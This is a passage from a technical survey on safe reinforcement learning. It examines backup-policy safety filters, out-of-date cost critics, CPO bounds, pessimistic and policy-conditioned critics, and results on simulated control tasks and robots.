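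Wagener and colleagues built the 10 million examples from a uniform grid of states and actions to cover states that the backup policy would not reach by itself. For each example, they took the action once and then followed the backup policy. They also used the higher of two network estimates for the action and the lower of two for the state, which makes the filter err on the side of blocking.

Ordinary training scores may not reveal a bad critic. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart, then checked whether the learned values could serve as a safety filter. These values were meant to approximate the best achievable safety rather than the safety of a stored policy, but the check applies to both. One set of networks kept the pole up for an average of 493 steps out of a possible 500, yet its values met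 the conditions for a valid filter in only 48% of the sampled states. Another set averaged 500 steps and met the conditions in 75%. The usual training error did not reliably identify the better filters either.

More training can only bring an old critic closer to its target, which is an advantage over a critic that tracks the current policy. The filtered agent's data can be used for this training if the next action in each training target comes from $\mu$. With enough coverage and a large enough network, the error can keep shrinking however much the current policy changes.

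### When the backup policy takes over too late

The proof assumes that the filter checks each action before the agent takes it. Real systems may check less often or respond late, and by the time they intervene, the backup policy may no longer be able to keep the agent safe.

A backup policy that brakes at half strength can stop the moving point from the previous section exactly at the limit of 5 if it takes over at position 3 and speed 1. If it takes over one time unit later, the point has reached position 4 and will stop at 6. The backup policy can't prevent this violation, though full braking would still stop the point at 5. A little later, no policy could keep the point within the limit. Tan and colleagues call such states irrecoverable and give the example of a car going too fast on a slippery road to avoid an obstacle.

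A critic for state-action pairs lets the filter reject an action that leads into a dangerous state. With a critic for states alone and no model to predict the next state, the filter can respond only after the agent has entered the dangerous state.

### What a poor backup policy costs

A less safe stored policy $\mu$ gives a weaker guarantee. If $\mu$ is the walker who goes fast half the time, the filter guarantees a cost value of at most 0.503.

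The backup policy can also limit reward. Wagener and colleagues compare the final policy with any other policy $\pi^*$, such as the best one within the cost limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger the filter before the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a probability of 1% costs at most 2 units of reward, out of a possible 100.

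This bound does not help on the ledge, where a walker who goes fast as often as a limit of 0.20 allows has a 93% chance of triggering the filter.

Weak braking lowers the speed limit that the filter has to enforce on the moving point. At the middle of the track, the limit is 2.24 with a backup policy that brakes at full strength and 1.58 with one that brakes at half strength.

### Replacing the backup policy

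An algorithm can reduce these drawbacks by replacing $\mu$ with a better policy from time to time. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a control barrier function. This function of the state separates safe states from unsafe ones and guarantees that some available control will keep the agent in the safe ones.

Finding such a function for a system with limited motors or brakes is hard, but So and colleagues prove that the safety value of any policy provides one. If $\mu$'s safety value $V_g^\mu(s)$ is zero or more, following $\mu$ keeps it there, so a safe option always exists.

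A second theorem gives the backup-policy argument for this kind of value. If a filter keeps $V_g^\mu$ at zero or more, the agent can stay safe from every state in $\mu$'s feasible region, whatever the new policy proposes. A level test is enough here, although it fails with cost values on the ledge. The safety value is a minimum, so it doesn't add up small risks that an agent could take repeatedly, and So and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible outcome.

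The filtered agent can sometimes do better than $\mu$. From position 0 and speed 2, for example, the point can't stop in time by braking at half strength. In states like this, where the safety value is negative, the filter searches for a control that raises it, which means braking harder than $\mu$ would. For this reason, So and colleagues treat the filtered agent as the new reference policy, learn its safety value from its own runs, and repeat.

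Each critic in this procedure describes a backup policy that stays fixed while the critic learns, so lag is not a problem if the critic has time to converge. The algorithm can also keep the old policy and its critic in use until the new pair is ready. It has to replace both together because each critic describes only its own policy.

So and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with up to 16 state variables, including an F-16 jet that had to avoid crashing while an adversarial policy tried to dive it into the ground. In another test, two quadcopters had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle. The initial policy flew in circles and ignored both constraints. After two rounds, the share of starting states that led to a violation was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. The filter also worked on two real drones with a four-legged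 robot as the obstacle.

So and colleagues proved their theorems for the exact safety value, not for a neural network's approximation of it. They stress that they can't claim any safety guarantee unless someone verifies the trained network. Their method also needs an accurate model of the system. They observed fast convergence over repeated rounds but did not prove it.

### Feasible policy iteration

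Yang and colleagues do prove that repeated replacement makes progress. Their method, feasible policy iteration, has three steps:

1. Policy evaluation computes the current policy's reward value in every state.
2. Region identification finds the policy's feasible region. It uses a feasibility function $F^\pi$, which is zero in states from which the policy never violates the constraint and positive elsewhere.
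3. Region-wise improvement updates the policy differently inside and outside the region. Inside, it maximizes reward using only actions that keep the agent in the region. Outside, it minimizes the feasibility function.

The ordinary cost value is one feasibility function. Another is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation.

In the proof that the feasible region never shrinks, the old feasibility function provides a bound for the new policy:

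1. Applying the old policy's Bellman update to $F^\pi$ leaves it unchanged.
2. The new policy $\pi'$ chooses actions that make this update as low as possible, so its own update can only lower $F^\pi$ or leave it the same.
3. The update preserves order, meaning that lower inputs never give higher outputs. Repeating it therefore never raises the values, and they converge to $F^{\pi'}$.

So $F^{\pi'} \le F^\pi$ in every state. The new function is zero wherever the old one is, so the feasible region never shrinks. The old estimate may be out of date, but it is never too low for the new policy. Yang and colleagues also prove that each round multiplies the distance between $F^\pi$ and the best possible feasibility function by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this guarantees only that the distance halves every 69 rounds.

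The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, deterministic outcomes and exact evaluation of every policy. The neural network version relaxes these conditions and treats a state as feasible if its estimate is below 0.1 instead of exactly zero. If the estimate is $\gamma^N$ for a state $N$ steps from a violation, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ this includes states 230 or more steps away.

When outcomes are random, the method checks only whether an action's estimated cost is below this threshold, even though the risk can accumulate over many steps. Suppose a walker on the ledge goes fast on 4% of his steps. A fast step then has a cost value of 0.092, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so policy improvement could switch him to going fast all the time. His cost value would rise from 0.074 to 0.671, and the old estimate would be much too low.

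The neural version also updates its policy and critics continuously from a replay buffer of 2 to 4 million transitions, so its feasibility critic can lag like any other cost critic. It still performed well on four control tasks with simple physics. The table shows the percentage of test episodes with a violation, averaged over three runs. Every episode started in a state from which the agent could stay safe.

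| Algorithm | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO (Achiam and colleagues) | 4.17 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.89 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.78 | 8.70 | 2.90 | 100 |
| SAC with a hand-designed barrier function | 4.17 | 0 | 8.70 | 31.11 |

Its reward was close to that of a controller that planned with a model of the system. CPO earned slightly more on the pendulum, also without violations. Plots from training show the feasible region growing towards the maximum one on all four tasks. This agrees with the theorem, but the tasks are small and have predictable physics. On four harder navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues report near-zero rather than zero violations.

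### Recovery RL follows the current policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) looks like an example of the backup-policy argument. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate recovery policy to keep the agent safe. The recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold.

However, the critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation under the agent's combined behavior, not under the recovery policy alone. The task policy is in control most of the time, and the recovery policy takes over for the rest. Both policies and the critic change throughout training, so the critic's target moves. The proof above does not apply, both because the target moves and because the filter uses a level test. The method has the same circularity as the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues.

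Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the task policy's environment changes as the filter changes, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. Standard results for a fixed environment would apply only if the filter stopped changing after pretraining.

The method still outperformed five earlier algorithms on six simulated tasks. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. On most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violations, either because it took over too late or because it was not good enough.

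Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much the online updates mattered on a task in which a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling others. Performance dropped sharply without pretraining on examples of violations, but much less when they kept the pretraining and froze the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. One possible reason is that the critic changed slowly even with online updates, since its target network moved only 0.02% of the way towards it at each update. Another is that toppling a block is dangerous whatever the agent plans to do next, so the risk depended little on the current policy.

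## Keeping a cost critic up to date

Many tasks have no backup policy that is both safe and useful, so the algorithm needs cost estimates for the policy it is training now. To keep these estimates up to date, it can limit how far the policy moves at each update, train the critic faster, or give the critic the policy as an input.

### Small steps with a corrected estimate

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, limits how far the policy moves in each update. It measures the move by the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Each round has four steps:

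1. Run the current policy and use the new episodes to estimate its cost value and its advantages.
2. Look for the update that most increases predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within $d$ and the average KL divergence within a limit $\delta$.
3. Shorten the update if the estimates from the sampled episodes exceed either limit.
4. If no allowed update would bring the predicted cost within $d$, ignore reward and take a step that only reduces cost.

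The predicted cost in step 2 is the old cost value plus a correction:

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \approx V_C^{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\text{old}},\, a \sim \text{new}}\big[A_C^{\text{old}}(s,a)\big].$$

This is the performance difference lemma with the old policy's states in place of the new policy's. CPO therefore needs no data from the new policy. It reweights each recorded action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it than the old policy was.

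On the ledge, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows the walker to change $p$ from 0.100 to 0.145, which raises his true cost value from 0.167 to 0.225. An uncorrected critic would still give 0.167, while the corrected estimate is 0.230. The correction therefore removes more than nine-tenths of the error caused by staleness, and the corrected estimate slightly overestimates the cost rather than underestimating it. With a limit of 0.20, CPO would stop the walker at $p = 0.124$, where his true cost value is 0.199.

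### What the CPO bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues also bound the error that remains after the correction. Let $\bar{A}(s)$ be the average old cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute value of $\bar{A}(s)$ over all states.

1. By the lemma, the exact change in cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\bar{A}(s)$ over the new policy's states.
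2. CPO averages over the old policy's states instead. This adds an error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance $\|d^{\text{new}} - d^{\text{old}}\|_1$.
3. By the inequality given earlier, that distance is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference in action probabilities.
4. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that average difference to $\sqrt{2\delta}$.

If the predicted cost is within $d$, it follows that

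$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For the step to $p = 0.145$, $\epsilon$ is 0.00075 and the last term is about 1.05. The correction is useful here, but the guarantee gives no information, because no walker's cost value can exceed 1.

The bound is loose mainly because it divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$. One factor of $1-\gamma$ comes from adding up advantages over a long horizon, and the other from the drift in the states that the policy visits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same step would give a bound of 0.011, compared with an actual rise in cost of 0.009. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which adapts CPO to limit the spread of costs as well as their average, has a bound with the same dependence and notes that it loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the designer also shrinks the allowed step.

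Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that guarantees that the cost stays within the limit $d$. It adds a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ to the predicted cost before comparing the total with $d$. On the ledge, with a limit of 0.20 and the margin taken from the bound, this update would move the walker only from $p = 0.100$ to about $p = 0.107$, roughly a quarter of the way to the limit. They expected such small steps for discount factors near 1, so they replaced the margin with the fixed limit on KL divergence.

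Neither version allows for errors in the estimated costs and advantages, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out. In the earlier example, the critic estimates a fast step at 0.162 instead of 0.182, so going fast looks slightly safer than going slowly. The correction would then predict that moving to $p = 0.145$ lowers the cost value by about 0.01, when the move actually raises it by 0.06.

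### How CPO performed

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, which was tested only on the circle task. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task. A method with a gradually learned Lagrange multiplier usually met the limit in the end but often overshot or undershot on the way. For example, its cost spiked at around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run.

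Both methods limited the policy's step in the same way, so the step limit can't explain the difference. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier itself adds no delay.

In most of these tasks, CPO also added a safety allowance to the cost. This was the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, as predicted by a model that CPO updated in every round. CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without the allowance, and adding it almost eliminated the remaining violations.

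Later methods change how the algorithm enforces the limits. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reshapes the region of allowed updates with a cost-dependent barrier. As the barrier's weight approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

*CSPO* avoids the compute-intensive matrix calculations that CPO needs. It clips the weights on recorded actions so that clipping never lowers the predicted cost, and ends a round of policy updates once the KL divergence passes a threshold. Its analysis shows that the error of a first-order cost prediction shrinks with the square of the step. On the ledge, halving the step to $p = 0.1225$ cuts the error of CPO's correction to about a quarter, from 0.0043 to 0.0011.

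### Deliberately pessimistic critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combines a limit on KL divergence with a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of a catastrophic failure. An extra term in the critic's training objective, with weight $\alpha$, raises the estimates for the current policy's actions and lowers them for actions in the replay buffer.

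The method also filters actions. In each state, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big(\chi - \hat{V}_C^{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $\chi$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\hat{V}_C^{\text{old}}$ is the failure rate in the previous round. If no action qualifies, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

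This threshold is very strict. For the careful walker with a limit of 0.20, it is 0.00033, while even a slow step has an estimated cost of 0.165. No action meets the threshold, so the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate, which is always a slow step. The walker never falls, but he gives up the fast steps that his limit would allow.

The theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues bounds the failure probability of each new policy:

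$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The last term is the same as in CPO's bound. The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks with more data, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average cost advantage. A large enough $\Delta$ cancels the last term and guarantees that the policy meets the cost limit.

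At the paper's own settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and with its general bound of 2 on $\epsilon$, the required $\Delta$ is at least 28. This is unattainable because the method caps the critic's estimates at 1. With the actual $\epsilon$ for the ledge, the required $\Delta$ falls to about 0.0105, which is still 14 times the true average advantage.

The method nevertheless worked well in five simulated tasks, including navigating among traps, pushing a block with a robot arm, and walking on four legs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. CPO also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, but much later than the new method. Some failures still occurred with $\chi = 0$, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Failure rates dropped below the chosen threshold after about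 500 episodes.

These results give little evidence about whether small steps help, because CPO and the unconstrained comparison method also limit the KL divergence. The improvement over them has to come from the critic or the filter. The amount of pessimism may not matter much, since performance was nearly the same with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

### Guiding the policy towards cheaper actions

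SGPC, Liu and colleagues' method, changes the direction of the policy's updates without limiting their size. When the critic predicts that an action exceeds the cost limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action, 15 for locomotion tasks and 63 for navigation tasks. It looks for one that lowers the predicted violation enough to justify the size of the change, then trains the policy towards the changed action. The agent still takes its original action in the environment, so SGPC is not a safety filter.

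A second multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It rises whenever the algorithm finds a better action and never falls, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy later becomes unsafe again. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier would have dropped while the policy was safe.

SGPC also includes a correction for an out-of-date critic that takes little computation. It shifts every estimate by the same amount, so that the critic's average output over a batch of states equals the average discounted cost of the current round's episodes. If the critic's estimate for the walker is still 0.167 after he has moved to $p = 0.15$, the correction raises the estimate to the true value of 0.231.

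The correction shifts all estimates by the same amount. This works perfectly on the ledge, which has only one state, but it can't fix a critic that is too low in some states and too high in others. The two averages also come from different sets of states. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as a heuristic. The correction affects only the choice of the changed action, so the ordinary multiplier still depends on the uncorrected critic.

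Liu and colleagues added SGPC to two off-policy Lagrangian methods, SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian, and tested them on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each result is an average over 500 test episodes from five training runs. With SGPC, both methods kept their average cost below the limit on every task. Without it, SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four tasks and TD3-Lagrangian on three. SAC-Lagrangian also earned more reward with SGPC on five of the eight tasks. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 5 on four tasks, and both methods stayed below it with SGPC.

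The paper's ablations remove other parts of the method but not the correction to the critic, so they don't measure how much the correction contributes. The average costs were also often far below the limit (zero on two tasks for SAC with SGPC), so the policies may have been safe even if the critic was somewhat out of date.

### Training the critic faster

The lag depends on how much the critic learns between policy updates. If each critic update removes a fraction $\alpha_e$ of the error and there are $K$ critic updates for every policy update, the estimate trails by

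$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\alpha_e)^K}$$

policy updates. The table applies this to the walker near the limit of 0.20, with the learning rates used earlier. The target-network column divides that critic's longer time constant by $K$.

| Critic updates per policy update | Delay of a bootstrapping critic, in policy updates | Delay with a target network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 17,600 |
| 2 | 800 | 8,800 |
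| 10 | 160 | 1,760 |
| 80 | 20 | 220 |

Strong off-policy methods for reward now commonly use 10 critic updates per policy update. In *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) tuned improved versions of two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and settled on this ratio for both. The original SAC uses 1 critic update per policy update, and the original TD3 uses 2. The improved versions earned much more reward, but they also had ten critics instead of two and normalized the networks' internal signals, so the gain can't be attributed to the update ratio alone.

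Extra updates take computing time and can't extract information that the data do not contain. Near the limit, the walker falls so rarely that eighty updates on the same few hundred steps may only fit the critic to noise in that sample.

Full returns remove the delay that bootstrapping causes, but they need many new episodes. Near the limit, an estimate with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 730 walks, or 58,000 steps. Repeating this for 1,000 policy updates would take 58 million. Liu and colleagues trained for 1 to 3 million steps per task. CPO, which collects new episodes for each update, was still above the cost limit on six of their eight tasks. They note that methods of this type may need more data to converge.

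Reweighting old walks can save data if the policy has changed only a little. Suppose the walker's $p$ changes from $0.100$ to $0.145$, and the algorithm multiplies the cost of each 80-step walk by the ratio of the walk's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. One hundred old walks are then about as informative as 17 new ones. If $p$ changes to $0.5$ instead, a few walks get almost all the weight, and the old data are almost useless.

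A one-step critic has a milder version of this trade-off because it can draw the next action from the current policy. Bai and colleagues analyze which transitions such a critic should learn from. Their bound on the critic's error has two parts, one that depends on the variety of the data and one that shrinks with more updates. Sampling the whole replay buffer evenly minimizes the first part. Favoring transitions that resemble the current policy's behavior, often the recent ones, can reduce the number of updates needed.

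They tested a sampling rule based on this analysis on two simulated tasks. It sped up learning for a running robot dog. For a running humanoid, it did not help when used from the start, so they switched it on later in three of the four training runs. The rule depends on features that the critic has to learn, which may explain why it did not help early in training.

For cost, however, favoring recent data has the further risk that the critic forgets rare disasters.

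### Refreshing the critic when the policy has moved

A fixed update ratio trains the critic more than necessary when the policy is barely changing and may train it too little when the policy is changing quickly. An alternative based on CPO's correction is to retrain the critic when the predicted change in cost reaches a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm would pause policy updates for the careful walker and retrain the critic when $p$ rises to about 0.107. This rule relies on accurate advantages for the old policy, and it could miss a danger that only the new policy encounters.

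Bai and colleagues build two such triggers into their theoretical algorithm. With one, the algorithm collects new data when the old data no longer cover the features that matter for the current policy. With the other, it retrains the critic when the policy has changed so much that the critic's guidance may be unreliable.

Only the first trigger was tested with neural networks, on one task, which had no cost limit and required a robot dog to walk. With the trigger, the agent skipped a substantial share of data collection and learned faster per environment step. The test had only four runs, and the trigger started at 75,000 steps in two and at 105,000 in the other two.

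### Why a fixed safety margin is not enough

A simpler option is to leave the critic as it is and add a safety margin to its estimates. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the critic still describes the careful walker. The corrected estimate is 0.217, which is high enough until he reaches $p = 0.138$ and too low beyond that. If the critic is accurate, the same margin is stricter than necessary. With a limit of 0.20, the walker can go fast on only 8.8% of his steps instead of 12.5%.

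The faster the policy changes, the further the cost critic lags behind it, so a margin meant to cover this lag has to grow with the amount the policy changes. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reliably grow this way, and the artificial cost in MICE responds only after the error shows up in new episodes.

The pessimistic critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues has a margin that grows in the right way, at least in theory. If the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, its extra training term raises the target by

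$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $b$ gives the frequency of each action in the replay buffer. The average increase over the current policy's actions is zero if the policy matches the buffer, and positive otherwise.

The size of this margin is hard to control. Suppose all the data come from the careful walker and the current policy has $p = 0.145$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the target rises by only 0.0011 per step on average, but bootstrapping accumulates these increases until the estimate is 0.087 too high. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the paper's setting, the estimate would be 0.87 too high without the cap, an error several times the true cost value of 0.225. The critic also needs time to learn the margin, so the margin lags when the policy changes quickly.

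### Giving the critic the policy as an input

A policy-conditioned critic learns a function $\hat{Q}(\pi, s, a)$ that takes the policy as an input along with the state and action. After a policy update, the algorithm can input the new policy and get a new estimate immediately.

In the ledge example, the policy is the single number $p$, so the critic would learn the cost value $V$ as a function of $p$. When the walker's policy changes, $p$ changes but the function does not. The critic therefore has a fixed target, as a reachability critic does, but it still estimates the current policy's own cost, which is the quantity that a cost limit restricts.

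A neural network policy may have tens of thousands of weights, so the main design question is how to describe it to the critic. Bai and colleagues compare their method, which they call a functional critic, with three earlier approaches. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy by the actions it takes in a set of probe states. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the network's weights directly. Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed policy-extended value functions, which first compress the weights or the observed behavior into a shorter description.

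| Type of critic | Description of the policy | Policies used for training | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation network | Actions in probe states | A set collected beforehand | Observed returns |
| Parameter-based value function | Raw weights | Perturbed copies of the policy | Observed returns or bootstrapping |
| Policy-extended value function | Learned summary of weights or behavior | Earlier versions of the policy | Observed returns |
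| Functional critic | Actions and internal signals in learned probe states | Ten policies that train together | Bootstrapping from a replay buffer |

Raw weights are a poor description of a policy because two networks can have very different weights and behave identically. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the actions. According to Bai and colleagues, the experiments on policy-extended value functions showed that using raw weights can reduce performance.

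### How functional critics learn

Bai and colleagues' functional critic runs each policy on 512 probe states. A transformer network turns the policy's actions and the signals from its last two layers into a list of 128 numbers. Training adjusts the probe states along with the rest of the critic, so it can learn to probe states where differences in behavior help predict value.

For a recorded transition and any policy $\pi$ that chooses a definite action in each state, the training target is

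$$r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}\big(\pi, s', \pi(s')\big).$$

One transition can therefore train the critic on many policies at once, and Bai and colleagues use each one for all ten policies in their ensemble. The only change needed for a cost critic would be to replace $r$ with $c$.

A policy-conditioned critic can also show how a change in the policy affects later steps. An ordinary critic for the careful walker shows that a fast step raises the cost by 0.0167 compared with a slow one, if he walks carefully afterwards. The slope of the curve at $p = 0.1$ is much larger, 1.39, because changing $p$ affects every step. The policy-conditioned critic's gradient includes both the effect of the present action (0.017) and the effect of the change in later behavior (1.377). Methods with ordinary critics usually get the second part by adding up the effects over all the states the agent visits, which requires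 data from the current policy.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, running it four times per task. On every task, its average reward was at least as high as that of every comparison method, including the improved versions of SAC and TD3. It did this without several common stabilizing techniques, such as using the lower of two value estimates as the target.

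The evidence for policy conditioning itself is weaker. Bai and colleagues' method differs from its competitors in several ways, and they say their main experiments do not isolate the effect of each. It also uses more computation per critic update because every transition trains the critic on ten policies. In a 2023 benchmark by Griesbach, the main earlier methods were not competitive with TD3, but the benchmark predates the newer training techniques that Bai and colleagues use.

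### Generalizing to a new policy

If the critic takes the policy as an input, avoiding out-of-date estimates depends on how well it generalizes to new policies. The critic has trained on earlier policies, so its estimate for the next one is accurate only if it has learned how cost changes from one policy to another.

Suppose a critic is trained on walkers with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.15 and fits a straight line through the values at the two ends. It predicts 0.245 for $p = 0.16$, where the true value is 0.243, and 0.72 for $p = 0.5$, where the true value is 0.50. The line overestimates the cost, which is the safer error, because the true curve flattens out. If going fast more often also took the walker onto wet rock, the true cost could rise above the line, and the critic's data would not show it.

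The theory of Bai and colleagues has a similar limit. It assumes that value is a linear function of known features of the policy, state and action, which they justify only for policies close to a reference policy, so their theoretical algorithm retrains the critic once the policy has moved too far. The policy input lets the critic serve for more policy updates, but the critic still needs retraining.

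All of these critics estimate reward, and none of the papers applies one to a cost limit. The reported rewards show that a functional critic can guide a policy, but a cost critic's estimates must also be accurate enough to compare with the limit $d$. Comparing those estimates with fresh rollouts from policies the critic has not yet trained on would measure their accuracy directly.

The policy input can also cause minimisation bias in a new way. If the gradient passes through this input, training can favor whole policies whose cost the critic underestimates, not just individual actions. In the worst case, a policy could learn to act carefully in the 512 probe states and recklessly elsewhere. Retraining the probe states along with the critic may make this harder, but the reward experiments do not test whether it does.
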